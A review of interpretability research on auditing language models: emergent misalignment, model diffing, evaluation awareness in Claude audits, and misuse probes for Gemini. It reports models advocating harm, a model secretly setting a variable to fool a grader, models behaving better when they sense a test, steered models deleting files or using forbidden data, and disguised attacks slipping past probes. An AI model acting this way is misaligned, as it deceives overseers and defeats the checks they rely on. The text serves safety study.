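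The best-studied case is *emergent misalignment*, which nobody had predicted. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues discovered this by questioning the model, and other researchers then compared activations to find what had changed inside it.

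### The toxic persona latent

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect is not specific to code. Working at OpenAI, they had GPT-4o write incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, maths and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of it on each set. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers during reinforcement learning also caused misalignment.

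The researchers measured misalignment with 44 prompts and a language model that graded the answers. To find its internal cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4o before its chat training:

1. *Measure the change.* For each latent i, they calculated Δ_i = z̄_i(after) − z̄_i(before), where z̄_i is the latent's average activity on the evaluation prompts.
2. *Rank the latents.* They kept the 1,000 with the largest increases, about one in 2,100.
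3. *Steer with each one.* They kept the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment in the original model. For these, they looked for the greatest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, and then kept the ten most effective latents.
4. *Interpret the survivors.* They read the texts that activate each latent most.

The most effective latent had the tenth-largest increase. It is active on quotes from morally questionable characters in web text and on jailbreaks in chats. Its peak activity distinguished jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona from harmless prompts (AUROC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (AUROC 0.93). Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm,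 including one for sarcastic bad advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening it is an easy way to fit the fine-tuning data, but doing so also strengthens its other habits. In support of this, steering the original model towards the toxic persona, without fine-tuning, lowered its loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct-advice ones. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls such directions gateway features, because one direction gives access to a wide range of behaviour the model has already learned.

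*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one explanation that doesn't involve a persona. Minegishi and colleagues proposed that training on one feature spills over to others whose directions are close to it. The two explanations are hard to tell apart by steering, because if the toxic direction is close to one for bad advice, adding the toxic direction would also make bad advice more likely and lower the loss.

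### Detection and repair

Among the models that Wang and colleagues compared, the increase in the toxic persona latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When they mixed correct and incorrect data, the 44 prompts revealed misalignment once 25% of the data was incorrect for health advice and 75% for code. The latent gave an earlier warning in both cases, as its activity rose substantially at 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero.

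The toxic persona latent was also more active in a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests than in a copy trained without cheating, even though the cheating model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. In further tests, the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

However, a developer who monitored only the toxic persona latent would have missed another problem. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, including harmless ones, some of its answers became incoherent and others misaligned, but the latent was not very active. They think this behavior has a different cause from emergent misalignment.

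Repairing the insecure-code model took little training and did not require an SAE. Another 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Although the health training brought the misalignment score almost back to normal, the toxic persona latent remained more active than in the original model, and the model was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

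### What the SAE comparison needed to know

Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the misbehaviour both to choose prompts that elicit it and to grade the effect of steering. They therefore also ranked the latents using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the evaluation prompts. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and three latents for sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten important latents fell outside the top 1,000.

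An auditor who read the descriptions of the top 100 latents would therefore have come across the toxic persona, along with about 96 others, without knowing which ones affected the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues don't know how to do the steering step without a test for the behaviour, because someone has to decide what counts as a bad effect.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on four open models with 9,000 or more changed latents each. It compared each misaligned model with a copy trained on good answers in the same field, instead of with the original model. A latent for medical vocabulary, for example, should become more active in both copies, so the comparison would cancel it out.

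Even with this control, most of the 200 latents with the largest increases were unrelated to alignment. Many tracked the structure of the conversation or particular tokens. The researchers read the descriptions and picked about 30 candidates per model, prioritizing subjects such as jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and refusal. Steering with one in five of the candidates made an aligned model misaligned. The most effective one, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. But the size of a latent's increase did not predict how well it worked for steering.

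Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with latents drawn at random from the same top 200. The highest misalignment rate each latent produced averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, depending on the model, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents they had picked. The comparison narrowed the search, but much of the remaining work depended on people knowing what to look for. Wang and colleagues avoided picking latents by description because they could steer with 1,000 of them and grade the results. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw can't grade results this way and doesn't know which descriptions to favour.

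The comparison also showed that latents for refusal, responding to a crisis and the model's identity as an assistant were less active in the misaligned models, which someone looking only for signs of malice might miss. Strengthening some of these latents reduced misalignment about as well as weakening the harmful ones.

### Supervised routes to the same behaviour

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found a direction for emergent misalignment without using an SAE. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues' method takes the difference between a misaligned model's mean activations for its misaligned answers and for its aligned ones. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. The method needs examples of misaligned answers, so somebody must already have noticed the behaviour.

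Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as "evil". It prompts a model to show or suppress the trait, extracts the activations automatically, and takes the difference between the means of the two sets.

Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predict how fine-tuning will change a model's traits and can strengthen or weaken those traits. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that the vectors can also identify the training data that will cause a trait. But subtracting a vector at a single layer does not always stop a model from acquiring the trait during training.

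| Method | What researchers specify about the behaviour | Data they use | Earlier model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE ranking and steering (Wang and colleagues) | Prompts that elicit it and a grader | Evaluation prompts | Yes |
| Difference of means (Soligo and colleagues) | Which answers show it | The misaligned model's answers | No |
| Persona vector (Chen and colleagues) | Its name and description | Prompts to show or suppress it | Only to measure a change |

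The SAE had no clear advantage over Soligo and colleagues' direction for controlling the behaviour. Its main contribution was to divide the change into parts. Latents for sarcasm were more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which also gave more absurd answers. A latent for understatement was more active in models trained on subtly wrong advice. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors. Soligo and colleagues also found directions for particular kinds of misalignment, but they had to specify each kind before calculating its direction.

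The written reasoning of reasoning models that had been rewarded for wrong answers sometimes included references to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT", so a researcher could also have formed the hypothesis that a persona was involved simply by reading it. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods for finding directions. Their report is useful because they tried both, but they did not measure the difference.

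Emergent misalignment is also a weaker example of an unknown danger than it first appears. Nobody expected training on insecure code to make a model malicious, but malice is a familiar concept. A developer who measured a persona vector for "evil" after every fine-tuning run would probably have seen a change, even without suspecting that insecure code could cause it. A list of a few hundred bad traits might catch many surprises of this kind. It would miss changes in unlisted traits, such as sarcastic bad advice, which few people would have thought to include.

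### Comparing activations on random text

Some comparisons require neither an SAE nor any idea of the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions j, they calculated the average difference in a middle layer,

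δ_j = average of (h_after,j − h_before,j).

The differences contained information about the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning data. The researchers converted δ_j into words using the logit lens and Patchscope, a method that inserts δ_j into a prompt that teaches the model to repeat a word. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added a multiple of δ_j to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text similar to its training data.

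They then tested whether an agent based on GPT-5 could use this information to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. These models had been fine-tuned to treat false claims as true, give bad advice, express a love of cats or hide a word. The agent could send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned versions of each model, and a language model graded its description of what had been learned from 1 to 5.

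| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Broad objective found (grade 2 or higher) | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent therefore learned more from activation differences alone than from asking 50 questions without them. In models with emergent misalignment, however, it often identified the subject of the training data but not the harm. Without asking questions, it reliably recognised bad training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of six such models. Knowing that somebody fine-tuned a model on financial advice is a good lead, but an auditor would still have to discover that the advice was reckless and that the model had become malicious on other subjects.

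The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always representing cakes, even when the text is about something else. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation along δ_j with the original model's value. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their own training data, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary web text.

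Mixing other text into the training data removed most of the traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and at a one-to-one ratio the agent could no longer identify the objective reliably. In one small Llama model, even the one-to-ten ratio removed the traces, though the model also learned the intended false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

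These results support the earlier worry that planted flaws are unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated training data as possible while checking that the model still learns its flaw. The worry applies to the studies of emergent misalignment too, since they also trained models on a single subject. For this reason, Wang and colleagues expected misalignment to be one of the most prominent changes in their models.

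### Comparing neurons

Researchers can also compare a fine-tuned model with the original neuron by neuron. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so each neuron in the new model already has a counterpart in the old one. Two separately trained SAEs divide up the activations differently, so researchers have to match their features before comparing them.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used this kind of comparison on models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. They looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours, and that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. In a companion piece, they found that what a neuron adds to the model's computation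 keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes changes in different layers easier to compare.

They also compared models before and after *unlearning*, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms similar to a backdoor. Comparing models is useful here because testing a model's answers may show only that it no longer gives the information.

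Research on persona vectors also suggests that fine-tuning reuses existing functions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found these vectors in the earliest checkpoints it could examine, and found that vectors from before chat training could still steer the finished models. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues could find the toxic persona with an SAE trained before the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had created a new concept, that SAE might have had no latent for it.

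Researchers have tried to get around this limitation by changing the dictionary. In a 2024 Transformer Circuits Thread article, Bricken and colleagues fine-tuned the SAE along with the model and tracked how each dictionary entry changed. A *crosscoder* instead learns one dictionary for both models, so a latent can belong to either model or both. Minder and colleagues found that the sparsity penalty can make a crosscoder assign a concept to the new model alone even when both models have it. An auditor could then mistake an old concept for one that training added.

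### Broad training and old flaws

Comparing a model before and after training narrows the search only if most of the model stayed the same. Developers train frontier models on many tasks after pretraining, including conversation, programming and tool use, and each task changes the activations. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, short training on one subject changed 7% to 27% of latents. The same share of OpenAI's dictionary would be about 150,000 to 570,000 latents, and broad training might change more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that studying longer training may require different tools.

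Developers can keep the steps small by saving checkpoints and comparing each one with the last, as Anthropic has done with versions of Claude. If a flaw appears between two checkpoints, fewer other changes can obscure it, but a flaw that develops gradually may be too faint to notice in any single comparison. Comparisons across larger steps may still reveal narrow training done at a late stage. When Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat models with the versions from before chat training, their agent still did about as well, because the narrow training stood out from everything the chat training had changed.

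Vetter and colleagues' control is also harder to arrange for a frontier model. They could train a harmless copy because they knew which answers were bad and had good replacements. A developer who doesn't know which part of the data caused a problem can't build the corresponding copy, though they could train several copies, each with a different part of the data left out, if they could afford it.

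An external auditor may not have access to the earlier model or to either model's activations. Even with full access, comparing the two models can reveal only what changed, so it will miss any flaw they share. Wang and colleagues found a flaw by grading the answers of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained without safety data for internal use. Before any further fine-tuning, the model sometimes recommended suicide to users who asked for help with a personal problem. Comparing it with a later copy that still had this flaw would not have revealed the flaw.

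## Use on frontier models before and after release

Researchers know what they trained into a model organism, so they can check a finding against it. A developer about to release a new model has no such reference and can check a finding only indirectly, for example by steering the model, rewriting its prompts or searching its training data for a cause. Most of the published detail about such work is from Anthropic, about its own Claude models.

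### What changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), published with the model, describes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The researchers began with model diffing. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version saved during post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns to act as an assistant. The SAE worked about equally well on other saved versions, so they could use it to compare an early version with the final model. They ran both versions on several sets of text and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had grown.

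Four of the sets test for misalignment by putting the model in an invented situation where it has a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer or deleting evidence. A latent for "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of these sets, third on another and fifth on the last. Latents for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also reached the top ten on at least one set. On documents like those used in pretraining, hardly anything had changed. On ordinary chat questions, most of the growth was in latents for conversation format.

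On one of the four sets, the "synthetic honeypots", the researchers recorded activations only while the model read the prompt, so the latents there can't have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. Such remarks could explain the latents' activity on the other three sets.

The researchers used their own judgement to pick these latents out of top-ten lists that also included latents for fragments of words, programming code and the colons after field names in a data format. They also replaced the automatic descriptions of the latents of interest with labels they wrote by hand. They had already noticed, without the SAE, that the model was saying more and more often that it was being tested. The SAE added evidence that the change went beyond what the model wrote, which was one of their two reasons for making evaluation awareness the main subject of the audit.

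A simpler comparison pointed the same way. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The researchers exaggerated the difference between two models by sampling from

amplified logits = new + α · (new − old).

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and setting α = 1 doubles its difference from the old model. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, made the model mention tests more often and earlier. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 worked through a scenario without calling it a test, while the amplified version began its response by saying that the scenario seemed designed to put it under pressure. The method also showed that Sonnet 4.5 had become blunter. It needs no SAE or labels, but it can only reveal changes that affect the model's output.

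Latents for deception or secrecy were not among those that grew, which Anthropic counts as mild evidence against strategic deception. It is only mild because a ranking by average activity will miss a latent that is active on only a few tokens. Two latents shrank on the misalignment tests, which is more encouraging. One is active on the writing of "mystical", often harmful AI personas, and the other on jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs.

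### Suppressing evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Developers can discard answers in which the model mentions being tested, but it may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers therefore steered Sonnet 4.5 away from representations related to evaluation awareness and measured whether it behaved worse.

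They tried 14 directions. Four were the latents that had grown during training, and six were other latents found less systematically, such as by looking at which latents were active when the model wrote that it was being tested. The remaining four were supervised. Each was the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario."

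| Test set | Answers that mention a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Most led to misaligned actions on 5 or fewer of the 100 prompts. Steering away from ten random latents at the same strength led to none, so the strength of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. Even the worst result was below the rate for unsteered Sonnet 4, which was about 11% on the honeypots and over 40% on research sabotage. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on these tests. An earlier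 version of the model was more sensitive to the same steering, and with some directions it behaved worse than Sonnet 4.

One honeypot gives some evidence of unspoken awareness of being tested. The model learns that it has been sharing its company's techniques with students, that a compliance scan is coming, and that it could delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When the researchers subtracted the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it deleted them. But it wrote nothing about the decision, which is unusual for this model when it misbehaves without steering, so the steering may have impaired its reasoning instead.

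The researchers also steered the model during 50 longer conversations with an automated auditor. Steering either the latent for fake content or the supervised direction for fictional scenarios caused several kinds of bad behaviour. In one scenario, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Overall, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations, and did not pursue goals of its own. Anthropic therefore suspects a fairly innocent mechanism, in which recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles.

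A direction that changes behaviour when steered may matter less in ordinary use. To check this, the researchers took ten answers from the earlier version of the model to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the four latents predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance, so something else must account for most of the variation between answers. The directions might also mix evaluation awareness with good behaviour, in which case subtracting them would remove both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the latents refer to ethics, but can't rule it out.

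Neither approach has a clear advantage here. The SAE needed training and two versions of the model, while each supervised direction needed only two short prompts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has pointed out that the most effective direction on the honeypots came from a pair of prompts, and Neel Nanda, who leads the team, uses the audit as his first case study in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. But someone had to suspect evaluation awareness before writing the prompts. The model's own remarks raised that suspicion, and without them the list of growing latents might have been the first sign.

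### Tracing replies in Russian to their cause

For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic also had natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a few paragraphs and often get the details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. The investigation went as follows:

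1. They read the NLA's explanations for a conversation in which the model had switched to Russian. The explanations described the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply, and before the message mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.
2. They counted the names of languages in the explanations for five conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the language of the eventual reply appeared early and persistently.
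3. They guessed at a cause. Some training examples might consist of a foreign message that somebody had translated into English and a reply that was still in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language.
4. They searched the training data and found examples like this.

The last step makes this the best-supported finding from the audit, because the faulty examples exist whether or not anyone trusts the NLA. Retraining the model without them would better test whether they caused the switching. The finding is less impressive as an example of discovery, because the problem was obvious in the model's replies and Claude Opus could later guess the cause without the NLA. The NLA did help the researchers choose an explanation worth checking.

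A second case from the audit shows how an explanation can mislead someone who reads only part of it. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions required it to report results accurately. The NLA's explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Read alone, those references could suggest a plan to mislead the user, but the explanations for earlier tokens suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that result.

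The researchers checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributes to a particular output. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active from the question onwards and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. They concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. A deception probe might have given a high score at the same token, but that score alone would not have distinguished noticing a discrepancy from planning to deceive.

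### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

NLAs also revealed a more troubling case in Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. One training task instructed the model not to use macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" without explaining why. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's explanations described reasoning about a grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead that grader.

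The model's thinking can't be checked directly, and a suspicious reader could guess the motive from the script alone. The researchers therefore studied the same kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 in a controlled setting. They asked the model for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a short formula that rewarded even numbers. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number, but with it, the model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's explanations stated that even numbers were rewarded and that this might be a test of alignment.

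To test whether this belief affected the answer, the researchers steered the model with an edited explanation, as they had when they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the rhyming couplet. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of the token at the end of the formula and steered only at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector, and it always answered with a number.

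This is better evidence than the couplet result, where the steering might just have promoted the word "mouse". Here the edit did not specify which number to write, so the explanation seems to have captured a belief that led to the choice. However, the behaviour depends on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

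### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured unspoken evaluation awareness across 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, since single conversations can't show how common it is. Seven of the evaluations test alignment, and nine test abilities such as programming and science.

In one of the alignment tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Anthropic reports that recent Claude models increasingly suspect that scenarios like this are tests, and sometimes write that they do. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail without mentioning a test, but an NLA explanation contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

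To quantify such observations, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. They ran the NLA on the activation at each token, and a language model judged whether the explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation did. A second judge recorded whether the model had said openly that it was being tested.

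The first judge had to distinguish references to a test from descriptions of a task that looks like one. It counted "consistent with swebench task format", which names a programming benchmark, but not a description of a question as typical of Indian chemistry exams. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. This agreement shows that the judge classified the explanations as intended, but not that the explanations described the model accurately.

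For comparison, the researchers used transcripts of real use. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. Taking this 4% as the approximate level of noise, they looked for evaluations above 5%:

- The NLA-based measure was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations.
- On 7 of those 10, the model never said that it was being tested.
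- Open statements exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

With 50 explanations per transcript, one false mention in about 1,200 explanations is enough to produce a 4% rate across transcripts, if errors are independent. The 4% also comes from a small sample, 2 out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate only slightly above 5% may therefore not differ from ordinary coding work.

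The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than the model's own statements. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a model considers the possibility of a test in 1% of its tokens, 50 random tokens will include at least one of these only about 40% of the time. But even the explanations for tokens right next to an open statement did not mention a test. The researchers don't know why, and leave the relation between the two measures to future work.

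### Three tests in place of ground truth

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction.

| What differed | How | Effect on the NLA-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the transcript | Evaluations or real use | Low in real use, higher on many evaluations |
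| The model's activations | Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness | Rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations |
| The prompt | Claude rewrote it to be more realistic | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations |

For the steering test, the researchers reused supervised directions from the audit, calculated by comparing a prompt that announces a test with a matching one that doesn't. The result held even on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, where the model never mentioned a test. They also reexamined audit transcripts in which they had steered the model away from evaluation awareness by increasing amounts. In six of the nine evaluations, there was almost no awareness to suppress. In the other three, the NLA-based measure and the model's open statements both declined steadily.

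This test is less independent than it looks, because steering adds a vector for "this is a test" to the activations, and if the NLA then reads those activations, it may just be detecting that vector. This would usefully show that the NLA can put the concept into words when it is present, but not that it can distinguish belief from related concepts.

Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem. For instance, one GPQA question gives a compound's measurements and four options for its identity. In the realistic version, someone has just made the compound in a lab and wants to know which of the four it is. Awareness did not increase on any of the 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise, and awareness was already low on some evaluations. The rewriting also removes the surface features of an exam, so an NLA that only reacted to those features would give the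 same result.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness, but they recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or versions of a prompt. A reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and the rule of one explanation in 50 is arbitrary. A developer could use these comparisons to decide which tests to make more realistic.

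Evaluation awareness already had a name, and Anthropic had supervised directions for it, so the study did not discover an unknown concept. The researchers say that a linear probe, a follow-up question to the model or other methods might also detect it. They prefer the NLA to a question because a deceptive model could lie in its answer, whereas training rewards the verbaliser for describing the activation fully. A probe doesn't depend on the model's honesty either, and it takes far less compute: one weighted sum per activation, compared with about 25,000 tokens of generated explanations per transcript for the NLA. The researchers did not include a probe in the comparison.

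### Probes for known misuse

After release, a monitor may have to check every message users send, so the amount of compute each check takes matters much more than in an audit. Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run NLAs even on every token of a model's training, though they think SAEs and linear probes might need little enough compute for this.

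Google uses supervised probes to detect misuse of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the Google DeepMind research that led to these probes. The research used requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but that training is not robust enough by itself. Checking each request with another language model might double the cost of the service. A probe uses activations the model computes anyway, and the researchers estimate that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

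Cyberattacks are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work. The training data therefore included "hard negatives", which are harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. It also included real attacks labelled by experts. The main probes were trained only on fairly short texts, but many of the test prompts were very different, including some of over 900,000 tokens with a harmful request somewhere among harmless code.

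The usual linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe scores each of 100 harmful tokens 10 and every other token −1. In a request of 200 tokens, the average is (1,000 − 100) / 200 = 4.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 100 tokens barely change the average, which is about −1.

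Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one. One of the probes that used maxima flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The design that the researchers selected is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the text, computes a weighted average in each window, and takes the highest:

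score = max over t of (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j), for j from t − 9 to t.

Here v_j is the score of token j and α_j is a learned weight, as in the attention probes that Kantamneni and colleagues used. The table compares this probe with three others and with two language models prompted to classify each request. One of the probes came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs automatically. The first two columns of numbers show false alarms, and the next three show missed attacks.

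| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests | Ordinary long prompts | Attacks in long prompts | Attacks over several turns | Attacks disguised by Gemini | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
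| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The overall error also includes four kinds of test not shown here. It gives false alarms on ordinary traffic much more weight than missed attacks, because nearly all real requests are harmless. By this measure, the best probes did slightly worse than Flash and Pro, although the researchers state in places that their probes did better. The size of the gap depends on the weights. The text gives weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, but the published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the weights in the text, Flash would have an error of about 3.1% and the selected probe about 4.2%.

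At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the selected probe would wrongly flag 7,000 of every million coding requests. The researchers reduce such errors with a *cascade*, which applies two thresholds to the probe's score. Requests below the lower threshold pass, the system treats those above the upper one as attacks, and only those in between go to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. When fewer went to Flash, the cascade still had a lower error than Flash alone, at around a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

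Another solution is to train on long prompts. This gave an ordinary attention probe an error of 2.38%, the lowest of any probe, but made training 22 times as expensive. Both solutions depend on knowing that long prompts are a problem. The attention probe that missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts did well on short ones, so tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed the weakness.

None of these systems is robust against people who try to evade it. For the disguised attacks in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each request into a story, and another model checked that the answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed more than 40% of these attacks. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

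Researchers at Anthropic have studied probes for detecting misuse and jailbreaks, and the DeepMind researchers cite their work as evidence that the method is promising and takes little compute. One Anthropic design keeps a running average of token scores, giving recent tokens the most weight, and uses the highest value that average reaches. In DeepMind's version, the running average at each token was half that token's score plus half the previous average. It missed 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and three quarters of harmless conversations about security. These figures are for a probe trained on DeepMind's data, so they don't show how well Anthropic's own classifiers work.

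### Monitors built on SAE latents

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, has a personal data detector that uses SAE latents. Personal data is a concept named in advance, so the detector does the same job as a supervised probe. The task seems to suit an SAE because names, addresses and phone numbers are common in ordinary text and look different from their surroundings, much like the regular expressions on which latents earlier beat simpler methods.

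Anthropic has used latents to monitor a model during training. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that tracks latents for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by a trick instead of doing the task. The system periodically samples the model's transcripts, flags those in which one of these latents reaches the top 1% of its activity, groups them, and filters the groups for worrying behaviour. One flagged episode involved a latent for strategic manipulation.

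Such a system combines an unsupervised dictionary with a list of named concerns. It can flag episodes that nobody would have thought to describe, as long as one of the chosen latents is active in them, but it will miss problems that activate only other latents. Because the threshold is relative, the system will always flag something, even if the model behaves perfectly. The number of flags therefore doesn't show how often the model misbehaves, and somebody has to read the transcripts to find out.

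### Anthropic's change of priorities

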